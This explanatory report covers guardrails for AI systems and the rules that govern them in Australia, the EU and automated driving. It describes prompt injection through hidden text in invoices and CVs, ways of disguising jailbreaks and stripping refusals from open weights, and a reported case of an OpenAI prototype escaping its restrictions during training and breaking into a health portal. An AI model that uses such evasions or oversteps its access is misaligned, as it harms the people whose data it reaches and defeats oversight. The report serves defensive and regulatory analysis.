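# Guardrails for high-risk AI systems and what regulators expect of them

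## What guardrails are and how rules refer to them

A guardrail is a technical measure that keeps an AI system within set limits or brings it back when it leaves them. These limits, called the system's operating boundary, are the stated range of inputs, outputs, actions or conditions within which it may work. For example, a guardrail may make a chatbot decline to explain how to make a nerve agent, or make a driverless car pull over when fog blocks its cameras' view. Companies combine guardrails with other safeguards, including access rules, account checks, abuse monitoring and channels for reporting problems.

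Developers need guardrails because nobody can list in advance everything a large language model will write or do. The model learns statistical patterns from text, and the patterns that let it draft a chemistry lesson also let it draft instructions for a poison. Governments in Europe, China and elsewhere have begun to write guardrails into law, but they disagree about what a guardrail has to achieve and what counts as proof that it works.

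### One request through a guarded chatbot

Imagine a bank whose chatbot can answer questions, read documents and make payments. A customer uploads an invoice and asks the chatbot to pay it. Someone has tampered with the invoice by adding an instruction, in white text on the white page, for any AI system that processes it to send the money to a different account.

The request first reaches an input filter, which checks it before the model answers. The filter is usually a classifier, a model that assigns content to a category, here "allowed" or "blocked". It has only the customer's words and the text of the invoice, with no information about how the main model will interpret them. Input filters take little compute, since a small classifier runs quickly and a blocked request never reaches the large model. Attackers can get past them by disguising an instruction, for example by writing it in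 a rare language, hiding it in an image, or spreading it over several messages that each look innocent. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its guardrails should prevent, and a universal jailbreak works across nearly all forbidden requests.

The next guardrail is refusal training, in which the developer gives the model many examples of requests to decline and adjusts it until it declines them. This puts the limit inside the same network that writes the answers. The model uses the whole conversation, which helps it distinguish a fraud investigator's question from a fraudster's. Refusal adds almost nothing to the price of an answer, but the developer must pay for the training, and users lose out when the model declines harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones. Because the same mechanism follows instructions and determines which ones to ignore, clever wording can get the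 model to comply with requests it should decline. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, anyone with modest equipment can train the refusals out.

Suppose the hidden line works, and the model drafts a message confirming the payment. An output filter checks the answer before it reaches the user. Because it examines what the model wrote, it can catch a plainly harmful answer even if the request was disguised. The check takes time, and chatbots display their answers word by word, so the company must either hold the text back until the check finishes or check it as it appears and cut it off partway if it is harmful. An output filter also misses harm that does not show in the text. "I have paid the invoice" looks harmless even if the money went to the wrong account.

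For actions, the bank needs a constraint layer, a component outside the model that enforces fixed rules on what the system does, whatever the model proposes. One such rule might bar the chatbot from sending more than $500 to an account the customer has never paid before. The layer checks the amount, destination and payment history but ignores the conversation, so nothing said there can override the rule. It is easy to run but hard to design, because somebody has to foresee each kind of action and write a rule for it. The $500 rule would also inconvenience customers with legitimate $600 bills, and it would not stop payment of a forged invoice for $490.

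When one of these stages blocks a task, the customer still needs an answer. Fallback means handing the blocked task to a safer mode, a weaker model or a person. The bank might pass the payment to a clerk, who can telephone the customer. Clerks cost far more per case than software, and one who approves two hundred payments a day, nearly all of them fine, may stop reading them closely. Fallback also works only if an earlier stage has flagged a problem.

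The system also keeps a log throughout. The log doesn't prevent anything at the time, but it is the only component here that spans many requests, so the bank can use it to notice that forty customers have uploaded invoices with the same account number. It takes up storage and reduces privacy, since it fills up with people's financial conversations. It fails when nobody analyses it or knows what to look for. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, described best practices and validated methods for monitoring AI systems after deployment as still nascent. Its reasons for monitoring them anyway included unforeseen outputs and drift, a gradual change in how a system performs.

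The guardrails in this sequence are of two kinds, and the difference matters for the law. Classifiers and refusal training are learned guardrails. They can handle wording that no engineer anticipated, but they make errors, and testers can estimate the error rate but can't guarantee that it is zero. The $500 rule is a fixed guardrail. It gives the same result every time, and an engineer can verify that the code does what the rule describes, but it catches only the cases it describes.

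### Error rates when harm is rare

A learned guardrail can block harmless content, which is a false positive, or let harmful content through, which is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the guardrail blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful requests that it misses. When harmful requests are rare, the false positive rate has a much larger denominator than the false negative rate.

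In an example with invented numbers, a chatbot receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the harmless ones, or one in two thousand. It therefore blocks 95 harmful requests and misses 5, but it also blocks about 5,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones. Just under 2% of its roughly 5,095 blocks are correct.

The general formula is short. If *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful requests caught and *w* the share of harmless requests wrongly blocked, then

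share of blocks that are correct = *hc* / (*hc* + (1 − *h*)*w*)

The share of blocks that are correct depends mostly on *h*, the share of requests that are harmful. On a service where one request in a hundred is harmful, about 95% of the same filter's blocks are correct. In a laboratory test where half the requests are harmful, the figure rises above 99.9%. A company can report the laboratory figure in good faith even though nearly all the blocks in its product are mistakes, if harmful requests are rare enough there.

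The company does have a dial to turn. A classifier typically gives each request a score for how likely it is to be harmful, and the company picks the threshold above which the system blocks. Here is how three settings might look for the same 10 million requests, again with invented numbers:

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught, of 100 | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
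|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80 | about 500 | 14% |
| Middle | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Strict | 99 | about 50,000 | 0.2% |

The strict setting catches four more harmful requests than the middle one, but it also blocks 45,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on the harm and on what happens after a block. Many people would accept it to prevent help with a biological weapon, but hardly anyone would to prevent swearing. At the middle setting, the 5,000 wrong blocks are an irritation if a slightly weaker model answers instead. But if the company closes the account or calls the police, about 98 of every 100 people it acts against at that setting have done nothing wrong. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so only a better classifier can reduce both at once.

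Filters tend to miss the same harmful requests, because a cipher that gets past one may well get past another. Adding a second filter therefore helps less than it would if the misses were unrelated, in which case two filters that each miss 5% of harmful requests would together miss only 0.25%. The second filter also wrongly blocks some requests that the first would allow. Attackers can also try again. Someone with a 5% chance of success on each attempt has about a 64% chance of at least one success in twenty, if the attempts are independent. Guardrails therefore rely on safeguards such as account checks, which limit how often the same person can try.

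A law that simply orders a company to block harmful content doesn't specify how much of it the company may miss, or whether wrongly blocking harmless content counts against the company.

### Australia's ten guardrails

Lawmakers also use the word "guardrail" for something quite different, a duty on an organisation. Australia offers the clearest example. Its Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024), in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, proposed ten "mandatory guardrails" in September of that year for anyone developing or deploying AI in high-risk settings, and for general-purpose models. The department's draft principles judged risk by the possible effects on people's rights, health, safety and legal position, on particular groups, and on society at large. (The EU has its own legal definition of a high-risk system, built largely on a list of uses.)

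Six of the ten guardrails are organisational. A company would have had to publish an accountability process, run a process for finding and reducing risks, give affected people a way to challenge outcomes, share information with other firms in the supply chain, keep records, and undergo a conformity assessment. The assessment is a formal check that the company had met the other duties.

The remaining four call for technical controls to some degree. Guardrail 3 combines data governance with cybersecurity. Guardrail 4 requires tests before release against "specific, objective and measurable performance metrics" and monitoring afterwards. Developers of general-purpose models would also have had to attack their own models to look for dangerous capabilities. Under Guardrail 5, people must be able to understand the system and intervene in it. Where live supervision is impractical, the design should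 let a person review and reverse the system's decisions later. Guardrail 6 covers telling people when they are dealing with AI and making "best efforts" to ensure generated content is detectable, for instance through watermarks. The department conceded that even the most advanced marking techniques had technical drawbacks.

None of the ten guardrails specifies an input filter, an output filter or a constraint layer. The imaginary bank would have had to identify the risk of forged invoices, then choose and document a proportionate remedy, which could have been a filter or a telephone call. Australia already had a binding rule much closer to a guardrail in the technical sense, although it wasn't called one. The department described an industry code, in force since March 2024, that requires search engines to take appropriate steps so that AI-enabled search does not return child sexual exploitation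 material.

The department consulted on three ways to make the ten duties binding. Parliament could amend existing laws sector by sector, pass a framework law for other statutes to refer to, or pass a single AI Act with an independent regulator. The department acknowledged that, under the sector-by-sector approach, duties that apply before a product reaches the market could exist only where the law already allowed them, as it does for medical products, and that harms could still occur in the gaps between sectors.

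On 2 December 2025 the Australian government released its National AI Plan without the guardrails. The law scholars Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, called this "a major reversal". Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, wrote both that the government had dumped its plans for the guardrails and that it was pausing work on them. Dumping and pausing had the same practical effect, because none of the ten guardrails had become law.

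The government gave its reasons in the plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. It argued that Australia's laws were already strong and largely technology-neutral, so they covered AI, and that existing regulators knew their own fields and could respond flexibly. A new AI Safety Institute would test models and advise those regulators, and ministers would introduce targeted laws where they found a need. Investment was probably also a consideration. The law firm MinterEllison, in *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, described the approach as light-touch and seemingly designed to accelerate investment and innovation.

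Academics disagreed about the decision in *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'* (2025), a set of comments collected by the Science Media Centre. Javaan Chahl, an engineer at the University of South Australia, thought it pragmatic, because a definition of AI precise enough for a court would almost inevitably include ordinary software. Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School also welcomed an approach that looks for gaps in existing law first. Joseph Davis, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, found the plan weakest on known and emerging risks. His colleague Timothy Koskie doubted that existing laws would cover AI, because they had failed to protect the news media and other sectors from the digital platforms. The Greens senator David Shoebridge, quoted by Australian Mining Review in *Federal Government's AI plan 'abandons' safety guardrails*, dismissed the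 reliance on existing law as "glib assurances".

Chahl's objection is serious against a general AI Act, but it has less force against duties tied to a particular use, such as hiring or lending, because the use mostly determines what the duties cover. The critics could have cited the department's paper from the year before, which found that Australia had few rules aimed at how companies develop and deploy AI. A customer who loses money to a forged invoice may have a claim against the bank under existing law, but the withdrawn guardrails would have required the bank to test its chatbot before the loss.

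Within a year, the government was again planning binding rules, but with a different target. On 15 July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced mandatory "Australian Standards for AI" in his speech *AI in Australia's interests*, with legislation to follow in early 2027. The law firm White & Case, in *Australian AI Update* (2026), called the speech a significant shift from a policy of voluntary instruments. But Albanese gave most detail on data centres' use of power and water and on artists' control of their work, and he said the government did not aim to legislate for every possible risk.

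A security breach then moved attention to the models themselves. In June 2026, an OpenAI prototype bypassed its restrictions during training and broke into a section of an Australian health statistics portal that held private files. According to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026), OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it sent a message to a generic inbox that staff check once a day. A government review of the case made 18 recommendations, including mandatory incident reporting and criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules. The government accepted all of them, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

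On 10 November Albanese announced a safety regulator and a set of duties for frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced models. According to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, the companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, allow independent evaluation of their models, publish their safety frameworks and promptly notify the government of incidents. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that the government has not set a date for introducing the bill.

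These duties would fall on a handful of large developers. The 2024 proposal would have covered firms such as an employer that screens job applicants with AI, or the imaginary bank, but the ten guardrails remain withdrawn for them. The OpenAI case still shows why lawmakers want organisational duties alongside technical ones. The restrictions on the prototype were guardrails in the strict sense, and they failed. Ministers were angriest afterwards about the three months of silence, which no filter could have prevented.

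### Five ways to write the demand

A legislator who wants to stop the bank's chatbot from paying forged invoices can write that requirement in five ways. The choice largely determines who decides how good the guardrail must be.

The most direct way for a rule to require a guardrail is to set the limit itself. For example, a rule could bar AI systems from paying a new account more than $500 without the customer's confirmation. Inspectors can check compliance quickly, and developers can code a fixed guardrail that matches the rule exactly. But fraudsters can also look up the limit and will send invoices just below it, for $490. Such rules suit harms that a drafter can describe precisely, and they become outdated as the technology changes.

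The legislator could instead require a minimum test score, such as the chatbot rejecting 95 of every 100 forged invoices in a standard test. China has taken this approach with generative AI services. A score makes companies comparable and gives them a clear target, and they will tune their systems to the test. A score that counts only correct rejections also rewards stricter thresholds, so a good test needs a second figure to limit how often the system blocks things wrongly.

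A rule that requires a risk process, as Australia's second guardrail would have, makes the company responsible for finding its own risks, treating them and continuing to review the results. Such a rule can apply to any technology, including ones that do not exist yet. Its weakness is that the company's documents are better evidence of diligence than of how well its safeguards work. A company can document every step carefully and still end up with a poor filter.

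A rule can also require an adequate result and leave the means open. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models comes close to this. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must judge whether a model's risks are acceptable and keep them acceptable with measures such as filtering, refusal training, monitoring and phased access. This kind of rule comes nearest to what the public presumably wants, but the company first defines "acceptable", and a regulator who knows less about the model then has to decide whether the company got it right.

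Finally, the law can require disclosure. From 10 December 2026, Australian organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies when a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, a decision that could significantly affect someone. Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, notes that having a person review the output does not exempt them. Such a duty does not require any guardrail, but it puts a statement on record that customers, journalists and courts can later compare with what the system did.

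Most laws mix these approaches. Australia's withdrawn proposal combined a risk process with disclosure and testing, and let the choice of metrics depend on the system and its use. The department based much of that design on the EU's AI Act.

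## The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and Australia based much of its withdrawn proposal on it. The Act imposes heavy duties for a limited set of products and uses and leaves most other AI lightly regulated. For high-risk systems, it prescribes a process for finding and reducing risks and sets results that the system must achieve. Most of these duties fall on the provider, which also chooses the guardrails. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name.

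### How a system becomes high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first applies to products covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body before sale. The second applies to sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a product component and CV-sorting software as an example of a listed use.

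Article 6(3) makes an exception for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human review, or only do preparatory work for an assessment. For example, a program that converts CVs into a common layout could qualify. The exception never applies to systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their likely performance at work, so a program that ranks job applicants could not qualify. A provider that relies on the exception must still document its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, simplified the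 registration but kept both duties.

Classification depends heavily on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising, sales materials and technical documents. General-purpose systems are hard to classify this way because they can do many of the tasks in Annex III, whether or not anyone built them for those tasks. Providers often respond by forbidding high-risk uses in their terms of service.

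Under the draft guidelines, a clause excluding high-risk uses does not keep a system out of the high-risk category if the provider's other material contradicts it. Suppose a company sells an office assistant whose terms forbid recruitment decisions, but its website shows a manager using the assistant to shortlist candidates. The assistant would count as high-risk. The same applies if a provider advertises its product for every purpose without consistently excluding high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. The limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials. The European Commission does not ask in this passage for a filter that refuses recruitment tasks, though one would presumably make the exclusion more believable.

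The European Commission published the guidelines on 19 May 2026, and they are still a draft. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the consultation ran until 23 July, and the final text is scheduled to be adopted at the end of the year. Even the final text will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the guidelines, so a provider that ignores them takes a risk.

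An employer that turns the office assistant into a recruitment tool changes its intended purpose and takes on a provider's duties. The original provider would normally have to help the employer by sharing documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. Under the July 2026 amendments, it owes none of this if it clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The employer must then prove that the system is safe without the original provider's help.

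### What Articles 9, 14 and 15 require

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, then estimate them for both the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Such misuse is use outside the intended purpose that a provider should expect from ordinary human behaviour. The provider must also test the system before release, against metrics and probability thresholds it chose beforehand, and revise its analysis when monitoring after the sale reveals new information.

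The article also sets the order in which a provider must address risks. The provider must first remove or reduce them through the system's design, as far as technically feasible. It then adds measures to mitigate and control the risks it could not eliminate. Finally, it informs the deployers, who use the system professionally, and trains them where appropriate. The provider continues this process until the remaining, or residual, risk is acceptable for each hazard and for the system overall.

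The order of these steps matters for the bank chatbot that pays forged invoices. The bank could design out most of the risk by preventing the chatbot from paying accounts the customer has never used. If it wants to keep that function, it can add an invoice classifier and a payment limit, then warn its clerks about the forgeries that still get through. Most filters belong to the second step. A provider that adds a filter to a system it could feasibly have redesigned has skipped the first step, even if the filter works fairly well.

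Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They also need a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. Providers must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. However, the article sets no limit on workload, and awareness alone would not help an overloaded overseer. Another article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, which helps only if those people also have enough time.

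Article 15 contains the most technical requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare the accuracy level and the metric in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or its surroundings. Redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, is one way to achieve this.

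Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attacks. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against tampering with training data or pre-trained model components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attempts to extract confidential information. The article does not name jailbreaks or hidden instructions, but both fit the description of inputs designed to make the model err.

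The Act's closest reference to an operating boundary is in Recital 75, which is part of the preamble. The recital, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75* page, mentions mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when it meets certain anomalies or works outside "predetermined boundaries". A driverless car that pulls over in fog would be an example. But a recital guides the interpretation of a law and creates no duty of its own, and this one offers the mechanism only as one possible technical solution. A provider without such a mechanism is not automatically in breach, though it has to show some other way of making the system robust.

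None of these provisions mentions input filters, output filters or classifiers, or specifies an error rate. The Act combines two of the five ways to write a demand, requiring both a risk process and a result. A provider could in principle comply without a filter if its system's design left little for one to catch.

### A CV screener built on a general-purpose model

An imaginary company sells software for ranking job applications. The software sends each CV and the job description to a large language model, which the company licenses from another firm, and gets back a score from 0 to 100 with a short explanation. Recruiters see the applicants in order of score. Annex III covers this use, and the exception does not apply because the software profiles people.

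The company depends on a model it did not train. Under Article 25, it and the model's supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. Free and open-source tools are exempt from this requirement, but general-purpose models are not. (The supplier has separate duties under the Act's rules for such models.)

Following Article 9, the company begins with the design. It can strip names, photographs, addresses and dates of birth from CVs before the model processes them. It can have the model score each criterion in the job description separately, which leaves less room for a vague overall impression. It can also give the software no power to reject anyone or send emails. These choices remove some failures entirely, and the company then needs guardrails for the rest:

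| What can go wrong | Guardrail | Evidence for the technical file |
|---|---|---|
| An applicant hides white text in a CV telling the model to award full marks | A converter that passes on only visible text, followed by an input classifier that looks for instructions to the model | The share of several hundred doctored CVs that gain a higher score |
| The model credits an applicant with a degree that the CV does not mention | An output filter that matches each stated qualification to a passage in the CV | The error rate on a sample that people have checked by hand |
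| A CV arrives in a language or layout that the company never tested | A boundary check that withholds the score and passes the CV to a recruiter | A list of tested languages and layouts, with the error rate for each |
| The supplier updates the model and the rankings shift | A fixed model version, and a rule that blocks any new version until it passes the old tests | Scores for the same CVs before and after the update |
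| Recruiters reject everyone outside the top twenty without reading further | A constraint layer that refuses bulk rejections and adds some low-ranked CVs to the reading list | Trials that count how often recruiters correct a ranking with planted mistakes |
| An employer uses the software to decide whom to dismiss | Access only through an open vacancy, and an input filter for staff appraisals | Misuse tests, and the warning in the instructions |

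The boundary check is the kind of mechanism recital 75 describes. The hidden text uses the same trick as the forged invoice, and the converter protects against it more than the classifier does because it keeps the text from reaching the model. The fifth row falls under Article 14, and its evidence is the most expensive to collect because it requires trials with real recruiters.

The technical file must show that the system complies with the Act and give authorities enough information to check. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. No outside body reads this product's file before the sale, because providers of Annex III systems generally assess their own conformity. According to the European Parliament and Council, designated outside assessors currently have a role only for the biometric systems on that list. An authority might not read the file until an applicant complains.

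The accuracy figure for the instructions is hard to produce for hiring software because nobody knows for certain which of two hundred applicants would have done the job best. The company could measure how often the software agrees with experienced recruiters, but this treats the recruiters' prejudices as correct answers. It could track the performance of the people it hired, but it would learn nothing about the applicants the software ranked too low. Article 15 does not specify a metric and has the Commission encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

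No filter removes the risk of biased ranking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 men and 500 women apply and are equally qualified. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, but the women average two points less because the model marks down career breaks. If recruiters read only the top 100 applications, the cut-off is about 13 points above the overall average, and the shortlist contains about 59 men (11.7% of the male applicants) and 41 women (8.3% of the female applicants).

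An output filter examines one answer at a time, and a score of 71 that should have been 73 looks normal on its own. The filter could search the model's explanations for words such as "pregnant", but those words may never appear. Removing applicants' names does not solve the problem, because career breaks, women's colleges and netball team membership still indicate their sex.

The bias shows only across many applications, and one vacancy proves little, because an unbiased screener would produce a shortlist at least that uneven, in either direction, about 7% of the time. Over ten vacancies of the same size, an unbiased screener would almost never produce such a gap. The company therefore needs logs from many recruitment rounds, including those of employers too small to detect the bias alone. If the software also learns from recruiters' choices, Article 15 requires the company to reduce the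 risk that biased results influence later rankings.

To compare groups, the company has to know who belongs to them. CVs usually indicate sex and age but seldom mention ethnicity or disability, and EU data protection law restricts the use of such sensitive data. The July 2026 amendments let providers and deployers process it when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias and synthetic or anonymised data would not be adequate. They must keep the data secure, not share it with anyone, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

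The company then has to decide how large a gap is acceptable. US agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that a group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the highest group's rate. In the example the ratio is about 70%, so the screener would fail. The AI Act sets no comparable number, so the company chooses its own criterion, justifies it in the file, and may later have to defend it to an authority or a court. It could reduce the gap by testing identical CVs with and without a career break and adjusting the scoring until the difference disappears. Patterns nobody thought to test would remain, and the company should describe that residual risk to employers who use the software.

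### Whether a guardrail can be a safety component

Under the product route, if a manufacturer adds an AI model to a product purely as a guardrail, to stop the product from doing something dangerous, that model might itself be a high-risk AI system.

The European Parliament and Council narrowed the definition of a safety component in July 2026 because they thought the old one could cover too many systems. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that serves solely for convenience, efficiency, performance or quality control unrelated to safety does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A manufacturer therefore can't exclude a safety monitor from the definition by labelling it "performance optimisation".

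Adding a guardrail can bring the Act's requirements to a product that previously contained no AI. For example, a manufacturer might add an AI monitor to a hospital pump that delivers a drug at a rate controlled by ordinary software. The monitor halts the pump when the patient's readings look wrong. It is a safety component because its purpose is to reduce a risk to health. Since such pumps need outside assessment as medical devices, the monitor is also a high-risk AI system.

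This penalises the more careful manufacturer to some extent. The reason is that nurses who trust the monitor may check the patient less often, so a monitor that fails silently could do more harm than having none. The manufacturer could avoid the classification by using a fixed rule that stops the pump above a set dose. The rule has the same purpose but is not an AI system under the Act, because it only compares two numbers and infers nothing from its inputs.

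The CV screener's classifier for hidden text falls outside the definition because it protects the fairness of the ranking and its failure would not endanger anyone's health. The Act still applies to it because it is part of a system that is high-risk under Annex III, and the company has to show that the whole system is robust.

A filter that catches conversations about suicide on a general chatbot can be a safety component, because it has a health purpose and the definition covers components of AI systems as well as of products. But this does not by itself make the filter or the chatbot high-risk. The product route also requires a product under Annex I that needs outside assessment, and an ordinary chatbot is not one.

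Critical infrastructure has a separate rule, under which Annex III directly lists certain AI safety components as high-risk. An AI system that closes a valve at a waterworks when the pressure becomes dangerous would be high-risk. A filter that only keeps out hackers would not be, because the Act's preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity.

Factory robots fall under different rules because the 2026 regulation moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

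### Unfinished standards and later deadlines

Providers have to reach an "appropriate" level, and EU product law usually relies on harmonised standards to specify what that level is. Private standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission then publishes a reference to them in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a provider that follows a standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement.

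The standards for high-risk AI are long overdue. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver them by April 2025. Both bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

The only standard completed so far, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning the procedures and responsibilities inside the provider's organisation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July 2026. According to the database Digital Policy Alert, it took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. A provider can use the standard to organise its testing, but must still decide how well a filter has to perform.

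The risk management standard, which matches Article 9, is further behind. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* lists it as open for comment from 7 May 2026, with publication planned for 30 March 2027. The German standards institute DIN (2026) ran its own consultation on the draft until 11 November. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". In its present form, the standard would require the CV-screening company to choose how much bias it accepts, and to record that figure and how it arrived at it.

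The cybersecurity standard, CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), is also a draft and went out for comment on the same day in May as the risk management draft. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry gives January 2027 for a draft standard on accuracy and robustness, but the entry's summary describes transparency, and a list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité now assigns the same number to transparency. The standards bodies have probably rearranged the series, so the January date is uncertain.

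The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets general security requirements for products with digital elements. A high-risk AI system that satisfies that act's conditions counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, but not the article's accuracy and robustness requirements.

The European Parliament and Council delayed the high-risk rules, citing the missing standards and member states' slowness in setting up the authorities that will enforce the rules. Annex III systems, including the CV screener, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, instead of 2 August 2026. Systems that are high-risk because of a regulated product have until 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

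The extra time may still be short. The Commission took about eleven weeks to give the quality management standard legal effect after its announcement. If the risk management standard appears on schedule and takes as long, providers of Annex III systems will have less than six months to apply it. They could start from the draft, but it may change.

A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the cut-off date can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This gives companies a reason to release products early. The exemption may help providers of CV screeners less than providers of hospital equipment, because a CV screener's provider will probably want to replace the underlying language model within a year or two, and an authority could regard that as a significant change.

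### The dispute over open terms

Legal scholars have criticised the vagueness of Article 15. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares the Act's language with that of machine-learning research and identifies shortcomings in how the article treats robustness and cybersecurity. The Act does not define robustness, and researchers use the word for several properties. A CV screener may cope well with typing errors, less well with CVs from a country it has rarely encountered, and badly with applicants who try to trick it. Measures against one weakness can worsen another or reduce accuracy. The duty to reach an "appropriate level" does not specify which property a company should put first or when it has done enough. Yet breaches can cost the company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower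 cap for small firms.

The argument for the Act's general wording is that precise terms would have become outdated. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers had to add a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. Any filter score they had set at the start would have applied to a different technology. Under Article 8, providers must meet the requirements in light of the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, so the duty becomes stricter as methods improve. The CEN-CENELEC draft defines the state of the art as what people in the field generally accept as good practice, which need not include experimental research. Under that definition, a provider could hardly rely on a defence that the field had abandoned.

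This defence is convincing for attacks, because methods change from month to month and a published threshold would soon be misleading. It is weaker for biased ranking. Comparing selection rates between groups is a decades-old method that works the same way for any model, so lawmakers could have set a limit, or at least required providers to publish the comparison. A fixed limit would have problems, since groups can differ in their qualifications for a particular job, and providers might adjust scores by sex or ethnicity to meet it, which can itself be unlawful discrimination. Requiring publication instead would avoid most of these problems.

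Open terms also give power to whoever defines them, and private bodies do this for harmonised standards. A non-governmental organisation complained that the process for the AI standards was not transparent, inclusive or accountable enough. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission keeps the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their standards before approving them, but she urged it to press them for more transparent procedures. Greater transparency would let outsiders follow the development of the risk management standard, but unless the draft changes, the CV-screening company will still choose its own limit on bias.

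## Automated driving and fixed limits on behaviour

Engineers and regulators have set firmer limits for automated cars than the AI Act sets for CV screeners, because instruments can measure a car's speed, braking and distance from the car ahead, whereas there is no agreed measure of a good hiring decision. Cars also provide a well-developed example of a guardrail that sits outside a learned system and overrides it.

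### Where a car may drive itself

An automated car's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the manufacturer has designed it to drive itself. One car's domain might be motorways in daylight, in no more than light rain and at up to 110 km/h, while another's might be every street in one city but no motorways. The manufacturer does not claim that the car drives safely outside its domain.

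In California the domain has legal force, because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has to approve it. *Advice Letter 0004*, a filing by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, records that the DMV approved a larger domain on 21 November 2025. The expansion added more of Northern and Southern California, including San Diego and Sacramento.

Some boundaries of a domain are easy to detect. A car that compares its position with a stored map can detect that the motorway ends in three kilometres. Boundaries set by weather are harder to detect, because the car has to estimate how far its sensors can reach. Suppose it needs half a second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s². If it can recognise an obstacle 100 metres away, it can drive at about 95 km/h and still stop in time. If fog cuts that range to 50 metres, its maximum safe speed falls to about 65 km/h. That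 may be dangerously slow on a fast motorway, in which case the car has to stop driving itself there.

Temporary changes such as roadworks, floods and police cordons are the most difficult, because maps and forecasts often miss them. The car has to detect them with the same cameras, lasers and software that it uses to drive. If the software does not recognise a row of cones as a closure, the car cannot detect that it has left its domain. California's 2026 rules address part of this problem by having the boundary sent to the company as data. According to Sierra Daily News, local emergency officials can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave or stay out of, and a company whose cars do not comply risks permit restrictions or a suspension.

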